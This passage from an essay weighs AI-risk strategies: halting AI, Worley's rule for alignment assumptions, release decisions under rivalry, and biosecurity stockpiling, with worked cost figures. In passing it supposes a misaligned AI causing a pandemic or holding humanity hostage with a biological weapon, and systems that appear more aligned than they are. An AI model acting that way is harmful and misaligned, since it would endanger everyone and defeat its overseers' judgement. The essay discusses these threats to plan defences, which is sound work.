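A halt would delay the benefits of AI, perhaps needlessly if alignment is easy. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands would need ever stricter controls, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could make these controls ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. This is a reason to combine a halt with some resilience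 work, but not to drop the halt if alignment is very hard.

### Assumptions that avoid false confidence

Researchers face a similar choice when they design safe systems, because they must make assumptions about questions that nobody can settle. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) proposes choosing the assumption with the lowest risk of a false positive, which means believing that an alignment method will work when it won't. He thinks rejecting a method that would have worked usually only causes a delay, whereas a false positive could deprive humanity of its future.

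Worley first applies the rule to whether moral facts exist. Suppose an AI wrongly assumes that they do, and takes "do unto others as you would have them do unto you" to be one of them. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. The AI could easily give them both what they want. Instead it reasons that Alice wants other people to go without cake, so she must want to go without it herself, and it reasons the same way about Bob and pie. Worley recommends that designers assume moral scepticism, which leaves the question open, so that the AI can learn from what people value and revise its view later.

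His second question is whether advanced AI will have a mind. Methods that change a system's code or behaviour should work either way, while methods that reason with its mind will fail if it has none, so the rule favours assuming it has none. Worley recommends the opposite because he thinks methods based on code and behaviour are very unlikely to succeed. People who select the system that looks most aligned tend to get one that looks better than it is, much as a funder does under the optimizer's curse. The same problem seems to affect the methods he prefers, since people would also have to judge whether a system's reasoning had really changed. His second case still shows that avoiding one kind of error can't replace estimating what will work.

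The rule also depends on what other developers do. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would do 100 units of harm, and rejecting a safe one would do 5 units of harm through delay. A developer should then release a system only if they are more than 95% sure it is safe. But suppose that if they wait, there is a 50% chance that a rival releases an unsafe system, and that releasing first would prevent this. They then need to be only just under 50% sure. Reckless companies could use the same calculation as an excuse, so it matters a great deal whether releasing first would really stop the rival.

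### Masks and screening

Stockpiling protective equipment is one of the better options that people with different views of AI risk can support. Reusable respirators would help nurses, power workers and food suppliers keep working during a severe pandemic. They work the same way whether the virus came from nature, a laboratory accident, a terrorist with an AI assistant or a misaligned AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument for other kinds of biosecurity. Even with advice from AI, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose screening synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. They also propose asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find gaps in the defences. They note that these steps help whether or not the threat comes from AI.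 People who expect a takeover have a reason to agree, since Harms fears that a rogue AI could hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon, and good defences would make that harder.

None of this helps much against a gradual loss of control, and a superintelligence could try something else if everyone wore masks. The expert tests could do harm if their results leaked. Masks and order screening carry less of that risk, and unlike many AI projects, they do little to speed up AI.

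Biosecurity may not be the best use of money even if several views support it. Suppose $1 billion spent on biosecurity removes 2% of the risk from misuse and 0.5% of the risk from AI takeover, while the same amount spent on alignment research removes 2% of the takeover risk and none of the misuse risk. The table applies these invented effects to Bentham's Bulldog's probabilities and to those of an imaginary donor who worries more about takeover.

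| Reduction in total risk, in percentage points | Takeover 2.6%, misuse 8% | Takeover 10%, misuse 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Alignment research | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Biosecurity helps under both sets of probabilities but is the best option under only one. A donor who couldn't choose between the two sets would have almost the same largest regret with biosecurity (0.11 points) as with alignment research (0.12 points).

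Work that many views support may also attract other funders. If a donor buys masks that a health ministry would have bought anyway, the donor has mostly saved the ministry money. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments underinvest in resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a few AI companies can take a single order from the president. Where they are right, a donor's money is less likely to replace public spending. A donor can check by asking health agencies what they plan to stockpile.
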